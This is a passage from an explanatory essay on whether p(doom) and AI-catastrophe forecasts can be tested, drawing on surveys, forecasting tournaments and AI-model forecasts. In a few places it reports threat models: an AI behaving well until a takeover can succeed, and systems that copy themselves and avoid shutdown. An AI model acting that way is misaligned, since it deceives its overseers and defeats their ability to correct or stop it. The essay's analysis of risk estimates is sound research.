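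Forecasters also have a reason to leave out anything that only they know. A researcher who had seen an alarming unpublished result at an AI company would earn more by forecasting as if they hadn't. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. Large teams don't help with company secrets, which outsiders may have no chance of discovering.

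The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the participants in the 2022 tournament who best predicted other people's answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have been better forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list skill at predicting others' answers as one of five types of evidence for identifying good forecasters when there is no time to wait for outcomes.

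But the same pattern could appear without any difference in skill if people assume that others think as they do. Suppose the group's median estimate is 1%, and each person's guess at that median falls halfway between it and their own estimate. Someone whose own estimate is 20% guesses 10.5% and misses by 9.5 percentage points, while someone at 0.1% guesses 0.55% and misses by 0.45. Both made the same mistake, but the error of the person at 20% is about twenty times as large. The tournament result is therefore only a weak reason to prefer low estimates.

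### A question about a panel

Asking people to predict a panel's answers can also cause confusion about what they themselves believe. An early LEAP report gave 23% as the average expert's probability that the world in 2030 would best match a scenario of rapid AI progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the experts had been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030, not how probable they thought it was.

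Titotal gives the example of an expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. The expert thinks there is a 90% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance that it will choose "rapid" if progress is not. The expert's chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The percentage of panellists who choose "rapid" differs from both probabilities, because the panel may be split. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

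The institute corrected the report. Its researchers defended the question, saying they can score it in 2030, when people may still be arguing about how rapid progress was. They also said their main findings didn't depend on the question. Titotal would keep a question that can be scored but also ask the experts directly for their own probabilities.

Asking directly matters even more for small risks. If an expert gives an event a 1% chance and expects a panel to be wrong 10% of the time whether or not the event happens, they should give a 10.8% chance that the panel will say it happened. Nearly all of that figure comes from the chance that the panel will wrongly say so.

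### Harms small enough to observe

People will eventually be able to score LEAP's forecast of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. The experts' median was 62%. The Forecasting Research Institute also put the question to superforecasters, whose median was 70%, and to the public, whose median was 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, so the superforecasters' medians together imply about a 35% chance by then.

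Someone who accepts that timing but starts from the public's 35% would put the chance of such an event by 2035 at about 17.5%. If one happened by then, the odds that the superforecasters' figure was the better one would double, and if none did, those odds would fall by about a fifth. This is much stronger evidence than a safe decade provides about extinction, though it concerns a much smaller harm.

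AI models update their forecasts every week on AIRO, the dashboard that Harford praised, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The four models at the launch in September 2026 were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The headline figure is the median of their forecasts.

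For AI-related incidents, such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics, the models forecast whether the total harm will pass various thresholds. The institute counts economic damage and illness as well as deaths, so 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage would pass the same threshold. At the top of the scale is a global catastrophe. These were the medians for it on 10 September 2026:

| Deadline | Catastrophe caused by AI | Catastrophe from any cause |
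|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

A steady risk of 0.01% a year would add up to only about 0.04% by the end of 2030, so these forecasts imply that the danger will rise steeply after the first year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the models also disagree, with estimates of an AI-caused catastrophe for 2050 ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the median of the four estimates is 6% and the highest is 7.5%, the two middle estimates must both be at least 4.5%. Opus 5 was therefore well below the other three and close to the 2% median of the human experts on LEAP.

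### When small harms predict large ones

As with asteroid impacts, a forecaster could extrapolate from small AI disasters to large ones if both had the same causes. If a single curve connects LEAP's estimates of 62% for an event with 50 deaths and 2% for a global catastrophe, each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only about 1.7 times rarer, and an event with 100,000 deaths has about a 15% chance of happening by 2050.

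People could check that curve as accidents accumulate. If AI accidents that killed thousands turned out to be a hundred times rarer than those that killed dozens, anyone defending the 2% estimate would need a reason other than extrapolation to expect a catastrophe.

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe think the number of smaller accidents is a poor test of their estimates. An AI takeover would differ in kind from an accident such as a power cut, because an AI system planning a takeover would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. A decade without accidents would therefore do little to reassure someone who expects this. Some LEAP forecasters expect early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything kills a tenth of humanity. If they are right, more small accidents might make a catastrophe less likely.

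Small harms are more informative about dangers that grow gradually, such as epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, and how that risk would change if AI models reached certain levels of skill. An epidemic that killed hundreds of millions could begin the same way, so a forecaster who understands the smaller epidemic probably knows something useful about the larger one.

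### Are AI models independent witnesses?

Agreement between AIRO and human experts is weaker evidence than it would be if the models had reached their estimates independently. The models learned from human writing, which includes many arguments about AI risk, and they can find LEAP's figures when they search the web. If their estimates repeat what people think, the agreement adds little support for the experts' estimates.

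The models are probably not independent of one another either. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.8, four models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used AI models in place of human expert panels. They gave each model several roles, such as malware researcher and intelligence analyst, and asked for estimates about ransomware. The estimates differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models playing the same role. After the simulated experts had seen a summary of each other's reasoning, these gaps fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. A large panel of roles played by one model is therefore not much better than a single opinion.

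*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also warns that when developers test AI forecasters on past events, as they often do, information from after the forecast date can leak into the test. AIRO avoids this problem because its models predict events that haven't happened yet. Their forecasts of smaller harms will fairly test how well they predict those harms, but not how well they predict catastrophe.

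### Questions that resolve by 2030

If a catastrophe would have early signs, people could look for those instead. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would noticeably change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions that could resolve. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much each possible answer would change their estimate of extinction risk.

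To be very informative, an event has to be likely to happen and has to change the estimate a lot if it does. Suppose someone gives extinction a 1% chance and would raise this to 5% if a certain warning sign appeared, which they think has a 5% chance of happening. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to about 0.8% if the sign doesn't appear. Under the log score, learning whether the sign appears would reduce their expected penalty on the extinction question by only about 4%, even though seeing the sign would multiply their estimate by five.

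McCaslin and colleagues scored their questions on a similar scale, where 100% means the answer would be as informative as knowing whether AI will cause extinction. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffectual. Another, which scored 3.55%, was whether AI systems would take over administrative powers in some country by 2030, for example by keeping at least 5% of its adults from voting in a national election.

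Popular questions on forecasting websites scored far lower, with the best of ten at 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The exact ratio is unreliable because it rests on quick judgements by only eight people about very small probabilities, but the websites' users were clearly not choosing questions to learn about extinction.

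For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute also used early signs to investigate the disagreement between sceptics and experts worried about AI. In April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people from each side for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well. The worried group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

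The two groups then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring them closer together. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a system able to do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics said such a finding would worry them more, and the worried participants said its absence would reassure them. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 out of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair.

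A small figure is unsurprising. Consistent forecasters can't expect evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction, because they would then have reason to move it already, so each side can expect such a move only from the other. The institute points out that if some question were likely to settle the matter, the two groups would probably disagree less to begin with. Halving the gap would take about 14 independent questions of this quality, and the real questions are related to each other.

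The collaboration did better at locating the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans on more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, their estimates were 40% and 30% respectively. The sceptics therefore also see a substantial risk that AI will turn out badly. Much of the dispute is about how quickly things will go wrong, and the indicators due by 2030 provide little evidence about that.

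### Consistency

Some combinations of estimates break the rules of probability, regardless of what happens later. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures these inconsistencies by how much money an opponent could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election. If they pay 60 cents for a bet on each party that returns $1 if that party wins, they spend $1.20 and get back at most $1.

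Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to AI forecasters and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, and for some checks the correlation was above 0.9. But when the researchers built a system that adjusted its forecasts for consistency, it improved only on the checks it was designed to pass and became no more accurate. Consistency seems to be a sign of skill only when forecasters don't aim for it directly.

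LEAP's published figures allow a rough check of whether the experts' estimates are consistent. An overall estimate should be the average of the estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely the scenarios are. If AI progress by 2030 could only be slow or rapid, the experts' medians for catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100 would imply a 24%, 25% and 38% chance of rapid progress, respectively. These chances should be equal, because the scenarios are the same for all three dates. Each expert may still have been consistent, since progress could also fall between the two scenarios and the medians may come from different people. Settling this would require checking each expert's answers separately.

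Passing would prove little in any case. Carlsmith's optimistic and pessimistic credences give very different totals, and both sets are perfectly consistent.

### Response to evidence

Lorenz and Fritz require any reliable estimator to be accurate and calibrated on similar questions with known answers, and to change its estimates when it receives relevant evidence. They don't require its estimates to be consistent.

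Researchers asked AI models to estimate how often an AI agent had succeeded on each of three benchmarks of hacking skill, given the other agents' results. With all names and descriptions hidden, the estimates on two of the benchmarks correlated with the actual success rates at −0.22 and −0.40. When the models could see this information, the correlations rose to 0.97 and 0.92. An estimator that gave the same answers in both conditions would have failed the test.

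The models did less well on more distant questions. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study in which human experts had forecast how much melting ice sheets would raise sea level. For 2050, assuming strong warming, the two models' medians were about 65 millimetres and the human median was 120. For 2300, the models differed by a factor of 2.6. When the researchers added newer observations, one model's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The new evidence therefore changed its estimates, but nobody can yet tell whether by the right amount.

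The models' written reasoning helped explain one disagreement with human experts. The ransomware question asked how much a victim would pay, assuming they paid, but most of the simulated experts had multiplied this amount by the 30% chance that a victim pays at all. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, one model's answers came within 6% of the human median. Written reasons could similarly show whether two people who give a p(doom) are estimating the same event.

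People can test the responsiveness of any forecaster, human or machine, by asking in advance what would change their estimate and then checking whether it does. AIRO's models forecast that the best AI system would score 176 on a general index of AI capabilities in March 2027. If the score fell in the top quarter of the outcomes they considered likely, their estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 would rise by a factor of 1.42. Anyone can look up the score that month and check whether the estimates changed by that much, though newer models may have joined the ensemble by then. McCaslin and colleagues suggest a similar check on their human forecasters when their questions start to resolve in 2030.

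Someone whose p(doom) stays the same no matter what happens would fail this test, whether the figure is 0.1% or 50%. The Cosmos Institute's complaint that nothing can correct such numbers is fair to people like this, but less fair to those who have said what would change their mind.

### Bets and interest rates

A contract that pays $1 million if AI kills everyone is worthless, because nobody would be left to collect or spend the money. Its price would stay near zero whether traders put the risk at 0.1% or 50%.

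A pessimist can get around this by taking the money first. Suppose an optimist hands over $100 today, and the pessimist promises to repay a larger sum in ten years if humanity still exists. With interest at 4% a year and no risk of extinction, a fair repayment would be $148. An optimist who gives extinction a 1% chance should ask for at least $149.50 (148/0.99), and a pessimist who gives it 10% should be willing to repay up to $164.50 (148/0.9). Any sum in between would be acceptable to both.

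Such an offer is some evidence that the pessimist is sincere, but it hardly tests whether they are right, since survival is likely on either estimate. A refusal is even less informative, because a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 4% has no reason to offer anyone more. The optimist also has to trust the pessimist to repay, and a 10% risk of default would make the deal unattractive.

Interest rates could in theory show what many people believe about the risk of extinction, because people who might not live to spend their savings need a higher return to save. In a simple economic model, the interest rate after inflation is roughly ρ + θ*g* + δ, where ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the growth rate of their consumption, θ is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer, and δ is the yearly chance of extinction. A 10% risk per decade adds about one percentage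 point to the rate, and a 1% risk per decade adds about a tenth of a point.

That difference is too small for anyone to detect. If θ were 1 and investors expected AI to raise growth by three percentage points a year, rates would rise by three points, three times the effect of a 10% risk of extinction per decade. High rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a disaster. A catastrophe with survivors might even lower rates, because people who expect to be poorer have more reason to save.

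Pessimists also have little incentive to correct a wrong market price. Traders can profit from an overvalued company when its shares fall, but someone who thinks bond prices don't reflect the risk of extinction can gain only by borrowing and spending before it happens. Interest rates may therefore not reflect what the best-informed people believe.

Interest rates can still provide evidence about very high estimates. If investors generally thought extinction had a 50% chance of happening within three years, they would want about 26 percentage points of extra interest a year. The US government pays far less than that to borrow, so the people who lend to it evidently don't think extinction is that likely, though they could be wrong.

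Insurance prices could provide more evidence about disasters that insurers would survive. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers lose nothing by guessing badly if they only fill in a form, but if they sold cover at the stated price, they would have a strong reason to get the probability right for any disaster too small to bankrupt them.

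The table compares what each test can rule out with what it leaves open.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Careless answers, and views that other skilled forecasters wouldn't share | Errors that everyone shares |
| Smaller harms | Badly wrong forecasts of accidents and misuse | A takeover without earlier accidents |
| Indicators due by 2030 | Explanations of the risk that predict the wrong early signs | Most of the gap between 20% and 0.12% |
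| Consistency | Estimates that can't all be right | Which consistent set of estimates is right |
| Response to evidence | Estimates that stay the same whatever happens | Whether they change by the right amount |
| Bets with payment first | Some insincere estimates | Whether a sincere estimate is accurate |
| Interest rates | The idea that most investors expect extinction within a few years | Whether the risk per decade is 1% or 10% |

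## How do selection, incentives and question wording shape the estimates?

If everyone who forecasts AI risk was already worried when they took up the subject, their estimates could all be too high, and neither reciprocal scoring nor a consistency check would reveal it. These checks would also miss estimates that were too low because all the forecasters were sceptics. Who chooses a career in the field, who receives a survey, how they interpret the question, whether they answer and which answers attract a journalist's attention can all change the estimate that reaches a newspaper.

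### Who enters the field and who stays

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect high estimates. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce that belief. Anyone who believes this can reasonably fear that the change will be for the worse. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a high p(doom) has become a way for people in AI safety to show commitment to the cause. The forecasting community overlaps heavily with the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, so people worried about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting.

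Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton describe AI safety as a close-knit community in which the same social networks produce research and recruit new members. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say it helps explain why the community relies on practices such as forecasting, while most scientists rely on peer review. If fifty safety researchers all say 20%, they may have got the figure from the same few essays and conversations, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than fifty separate judgements. But good arguments would also spread quickly through such a community, so the way its beliefs spread can't show that they are too pessimistic.

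These mechanisms are plausible but unmeasured. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some data from a survey of 111 AI experts, whose answers formed two clusters. Some experts saw future AI as a tool that people can always switch off, and others saw it as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. Those who saw AI as a tool knew less about safety research. For example, 41% of the experts who knew little about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well.

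Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't come across the research. The evidence for this is weak. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves, were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worried people also have more reason to read about safety, and people who find the first few arguments unconvincing may stop reading.

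In a small experiment within Field's survey, each expert read a randomly assigned passage, either a warning about advanced technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Neither passage changed their opinions much. This counts slightly against the idea that sceptics only lack information, although people learn little about a field from five minutes of reading.

The survey also shows how much results depend on whom a researcher invites. Only about ten of the 111 experts worked in AI safety, and most of those came from the fellowship through which Field ran the survey. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), experts rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.6, academics 3.3 and people in industry 3.6. A sample with equal numbers of safety researchers and academics would average on the disagree side, while Field's sample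 was close to neutral.

Departures also change a group's average estimate. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the average p(doom) among the remaining staff presumably fell a little, though none of them had changed their mind. If worried people leave AI companies and unworried people leave AI safety, the two groups' averages will move apart without any new evidence.

### Pressures towards low estimates

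Employees who own shares in an AI company could lose a lot of money if governments restricted its products, which gives them an incentive to believe the products are safe. NASA's managers had a similar incentive, because they had a programme to protect, and they badly underestimated the danger of the Space Shuttle.

Commercial interest can also favour high estimates, because warning that a product might end the world advertises its power. Some people read Hubinger's post that way. In Field's survey, people in industry were the most likely to say that others overstate the risks, but the survey included only about 18 of them, and people who already think AI is safe may be more willing to build it. There is little evidence on how large either effect is.

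Researchers may also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), about 55% of respondents said people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. A researcher who expects that reaction from colleagues has a reason to give a low number in public, or none at all. Anonymous surveys remove most of this pressure, an advantage over collections of public statements.

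Superforecasters face a different kind of selection. They earned their title on questions about the next few months, a period in which most things stay the same. Suppose the changes that forecasters are asked about happen 10% of the time. Someone who always gives change a 10% chance will have an average Brier score of 0.09, and someone who always says 20% will score 0.10. Because lower scores are better, a tournament with enough questions will pick the first person. If both then forecast a subject where change happens 30% of the time, the first will score 0.25 and the second 0.22. The tournament rewarded an expectation that was accurate for its own questions but too low for the new subject. Superforecasters' low estimates of AI progress in 2022 fit this pattern, though their later forecasts show that they can unlearn it.

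### Who answers

The largest survey on extinction risk from AI shows how much nonresponse can matter. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran it in October 2023. Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could find who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered participants $50 because a pilot had shown that paying people greatly increased replies. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

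One question asked respondents to assume that AI will some day outperform humans at every task, and to estimate how good or bad the long-run result would be. About 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. This is a fact about the respondents. The share among everyone invited depends on the roughly 15,700 people who didn't reply:

| Assumption about who replied | Share of everyone invited giving at least 10% |
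|---|---|
| None of the people who didn't reply would have given 10% | 6% |
| People giving at least 10% were three times as likely to reply | 17% |
| They were twice as likely to reply | 23% |
| They were equally likely to reply | 38% |
| They were half as likely to reply | 55% |
| All of the people who didn't reply would have given at least 10% | 91% |

Of the people surveyed, 15% replied, and 38% of those gave a probability of at least 10%. The share among everyone surveyed would be about 6% if none of the nonrespondents would have given such an answer, and about 91% if all of them would have. On a differently worded question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the same calculation gives a range of 8% to 93%. Across the two questions, the data alone are therefore consistent with any share from 6% to 93%.

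The extreme cases are unlikely, and AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's lead author Katja Grace, gives several reasons to expect a much smaller bias. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, so most people didn't know the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the extinction questions. Some groups did reply less often. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate pulled the survey's figures down.

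Those gaps are smaller than the twofold difference in the table, which would mean that 24% of the worried researchers replied and 12% of the others did. But AI Impacts could only compare groups it could identify, such as women or people in industry, and it had no way to know what people who ignored the email thought about extinction.

AI Impacts' best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of AI smarter than humans. Their median probability for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5%, the same as everyone else's, so people with a lifelong interest in AI risk clearly didn't create that median. Only about 10% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs. Even if all of them gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, about 31% of the other respondents must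 have done so too.

This defence shows that 5% is a fair summary of what the respondents said, but also that people who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as people who had studied it. For many of them, 5% may just have been a natural way to say "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The survey is better evidence about opinion in the field than about the risk.

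Around 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. That count doesn't depend on the views of people who didn't respond to the survey. As AI Impacts points out, it disproved the claim, often made before, that nobody working in AI was worried.

Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but the later version doesn't seem to have replaced the 2023 one as the standard source on extinction. In November 2026, Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* still used the 2023 answers as the benchmark for researchers' views. A larger 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts, so its worst-case ranges would be even wider.

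In 2023, respondents thought AI would need 27 years to have an even chance of solving a problem like those with a Millennium Prize, but AI did it in three. People who were that surprised by AI's abilities may well have changed their minds about its dangers, in either direction, so the 2023 answers may not reflect their current views.

A self-selected sample can differ much more from the field as a whole. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on AI risk. They also weren't AI researchers, answered more than two years later and chose from ranges in reply to a slightly different question, so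 we can't tell how much of the tenfold gap comes from selection alone.

### What the question does to the answer

AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The table combines results from the first report, by Grace and colleagues, with shares from the 2025 journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

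| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, if AI outperforms humans at everything | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

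If people die out because they fail to control advanced AI, then AI advances have caused extinction. The last row's event is therefore a special case of the second row's and can't be more likely, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have had similar opinions. If wording made no difference, there would be less than a 1% chance of such a large gap between the two means. The 2022 survey had the same pair of medians.

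Naming a cause probably raised the estimates because it brings a particular story to mind, and a story is easier to believe than a bare outcome. But the doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents favoured round numbers, so the median jumps to 10% once half of them answer at least 10%. That share rose only from 47% to 51%, and the mean rose by about a fifth.

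The format mattered more. In the first row, respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The question assumed that very capable AI exists, which should make a catastrophe more likely. But the mean for the extremely bad outcome was 9%, a little over half the 16.2% people gave when asked about extinction alone. Seeing the good outcomes listed next to the bad one probably reminded respondents how many other ways things could go.

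Answers from members of the public can vary far more with how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two formats. One format showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". It produced estimates nearly a million times lower than the other format.

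The low answers aren't obviously better. People asked for a percentage tend to give whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. An example about lightning prompts very small numbers, and one about Russian roulette would presumably prompt large ones. When a change of format can move an answer by a factor of a million, most of these people probably had no settled belief to report. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

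AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own survey. A researcher who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many others answered 10% or more, and it would be odd if they all meant tiny fractions. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject, and had presumably seen many other small probabilities by then, also gave similar or slightly higher figures. These are good reasons to think that the 5% isn't a million times too high, but they don't rule out an error of two or three times, since answers to the survey's own questions differed by that much.

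### Eighteen catastrophic risks out of 24

In June 2026, Noetel published the results of a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. For 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk considered, the 272 experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030. The LEAP experts' median estimate for an AI-related global catastrophe by 2030 was 0.3%. A reader who sees both figures could conclude that experts disagree sharply or that they don't know how likely a catastrophe is.

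Most of the gap comes from how each study defines "catastrophic". LEAP's threshold is the death of more than a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people. Noetel's experts could count any one of a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. False information, with a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, is probably on the list more because it could damage democracy than because the experts expect it to kill a million people.

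LEAP's other questions allow an estimate of how much the definition matters. Its experts gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. They also gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by the end of 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by that date. If the risk is steady through 2035, about half of that, or roughly 16 percentage points, falls before the end of 2030.

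| Event and source | Chance by 2030 |
|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die (LEAP) | 0.3% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (calculated from LEAP) | About 16% |
| Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, with pragmatic safety measures (Noetel) | 12% |
| The same, with no new safety measures (Noetel) | 21.5% |

LEAP and Noetel use similar financial thresholds, and LEAP's figure falls between Noetel's two estimates for the highest-rated risk. The comparison is rough, because LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than Noetel's one million, but only Noetel's experts could count intangible harms. Still, the two panels may not disagree much.

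Several smaller choices also push Noetel's headline figures up. The figures are for a scenario in which nobody adds new safety measures, whereas LEAP's experts could allow for a response. Noetel also reports averages instead of the medians LEAP uses, and on one of the AI Impacts questions the average was three times the median. Finally, Noetel's experts rated only the risks they specialised in, and people may specialise in a danger because they think it is serious. Specialists may also understand the danger better, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

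The count of 18 could also easily change. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so another sample of experts could have put that risk below 10%. Noetel calls 10% a convenient reference level and warns that small changes to the definitions could move some risks across it. The 24 figures also can't be added together, because a single cyberattack could count under several headings.

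### Whose answer people quote

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's public summary, opens with the finding that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes. It defines catastrophe further down the page, so a reader who stops at the first line could easily imagine something close to LEAP's event.

Writers can also choose among several headline figures from the AI Impacts results. They can truthfully report that the median researcher puts the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5%, that the average is 16%, or that almost half give at least 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) quotes an average of 14.4% within 100 years, for which the median was 5%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, quotes the 38% who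 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. A writer who wanted to reassure people could instead quote the 68% in the same survey who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

Even careful researchers sometimes present one group's estimate as if it were every forecaster's. Noetel's introduction says that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

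Quoting individuals adds further selection. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the high estimates from that autumn's debate. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50%, without giving a date in the cited statement. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people may be right, but their estimates are weak evidence of what most researchers think. In the 2023 survey, one respondent in ten gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 25% chance, so a journalist could have found hundreds of researchers with high estimates to interview, even though most respondents gave lower ones.

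Published figures influence later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's medians are now an obvious starting point for anyone whose pay depends on matching other forecasters, so later estimates could move closer together without any new evidence. AI models may also repeat published figures. Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question, and their answers put the risk at 10%. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect the models' training data, including polls of experts, and choices developers made when aligning the models.

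### When selection justifies a correction

Almost all vaccine researchers think that vaccines work, and almost all homeopaths think that homeopathy works. Both groups are highly selected, since few people devote a career to a treatment they consider useless. We know from clinical trials that the vaccine researchers are right and the homeopaths are wrong, and we could not have learned this from how the groups formed.

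People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to become AI safety researchers whether or not they are right, so the fact that these researchers are worried is weak evidence that the danger is real. This selection is a reason to give less weight to the number of them who agree, but it is not by itself a reason to move towards the view that the danger is imaginary.

Correcting a bias requires an estimate of its size. Surveyors can get one for non-response. AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether those reluctant to take part answer differently. If the extra money doubled the response rate and the new respondents were half as likely to give at least 10%, readers would have good grounds for lowering the 38%. That would correct only the measurement of what researchers believe, and their beliefs about AI could be wrong even if all 18,459 had answered.

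Correcting for who enters the field is much harder, because it requires knowing what equally capable people would conclude if they studied the subject without having chosen to. Researchers could assign places on an AI risk course by lottery and ask students for their estimates before and after, but a course involves far less study than a career. Until there is evidence of this kind, dividing safety researchers' estimates by ten to correct for selection is no better supported than the estimates themselves, and neither is multiplying superforecasters' estimates by ten on the grounds that superforecasters are too used to a stable world.

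Selection can affect which arguments exist, because people worried about AI will have searched harder for ways it could go wrong than for reasons it might not, and sceptics will have done the reverse. It doesn't affect whether an argument is sound, and a reader can check each of Carlsmith's premises without knowing how he came to work on AI. A reader who suspects that some arguments are missing has good reason to look for them, but can't know beforehand how much they will change the estimate.

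## How far should an untested estimate move someone's own view?

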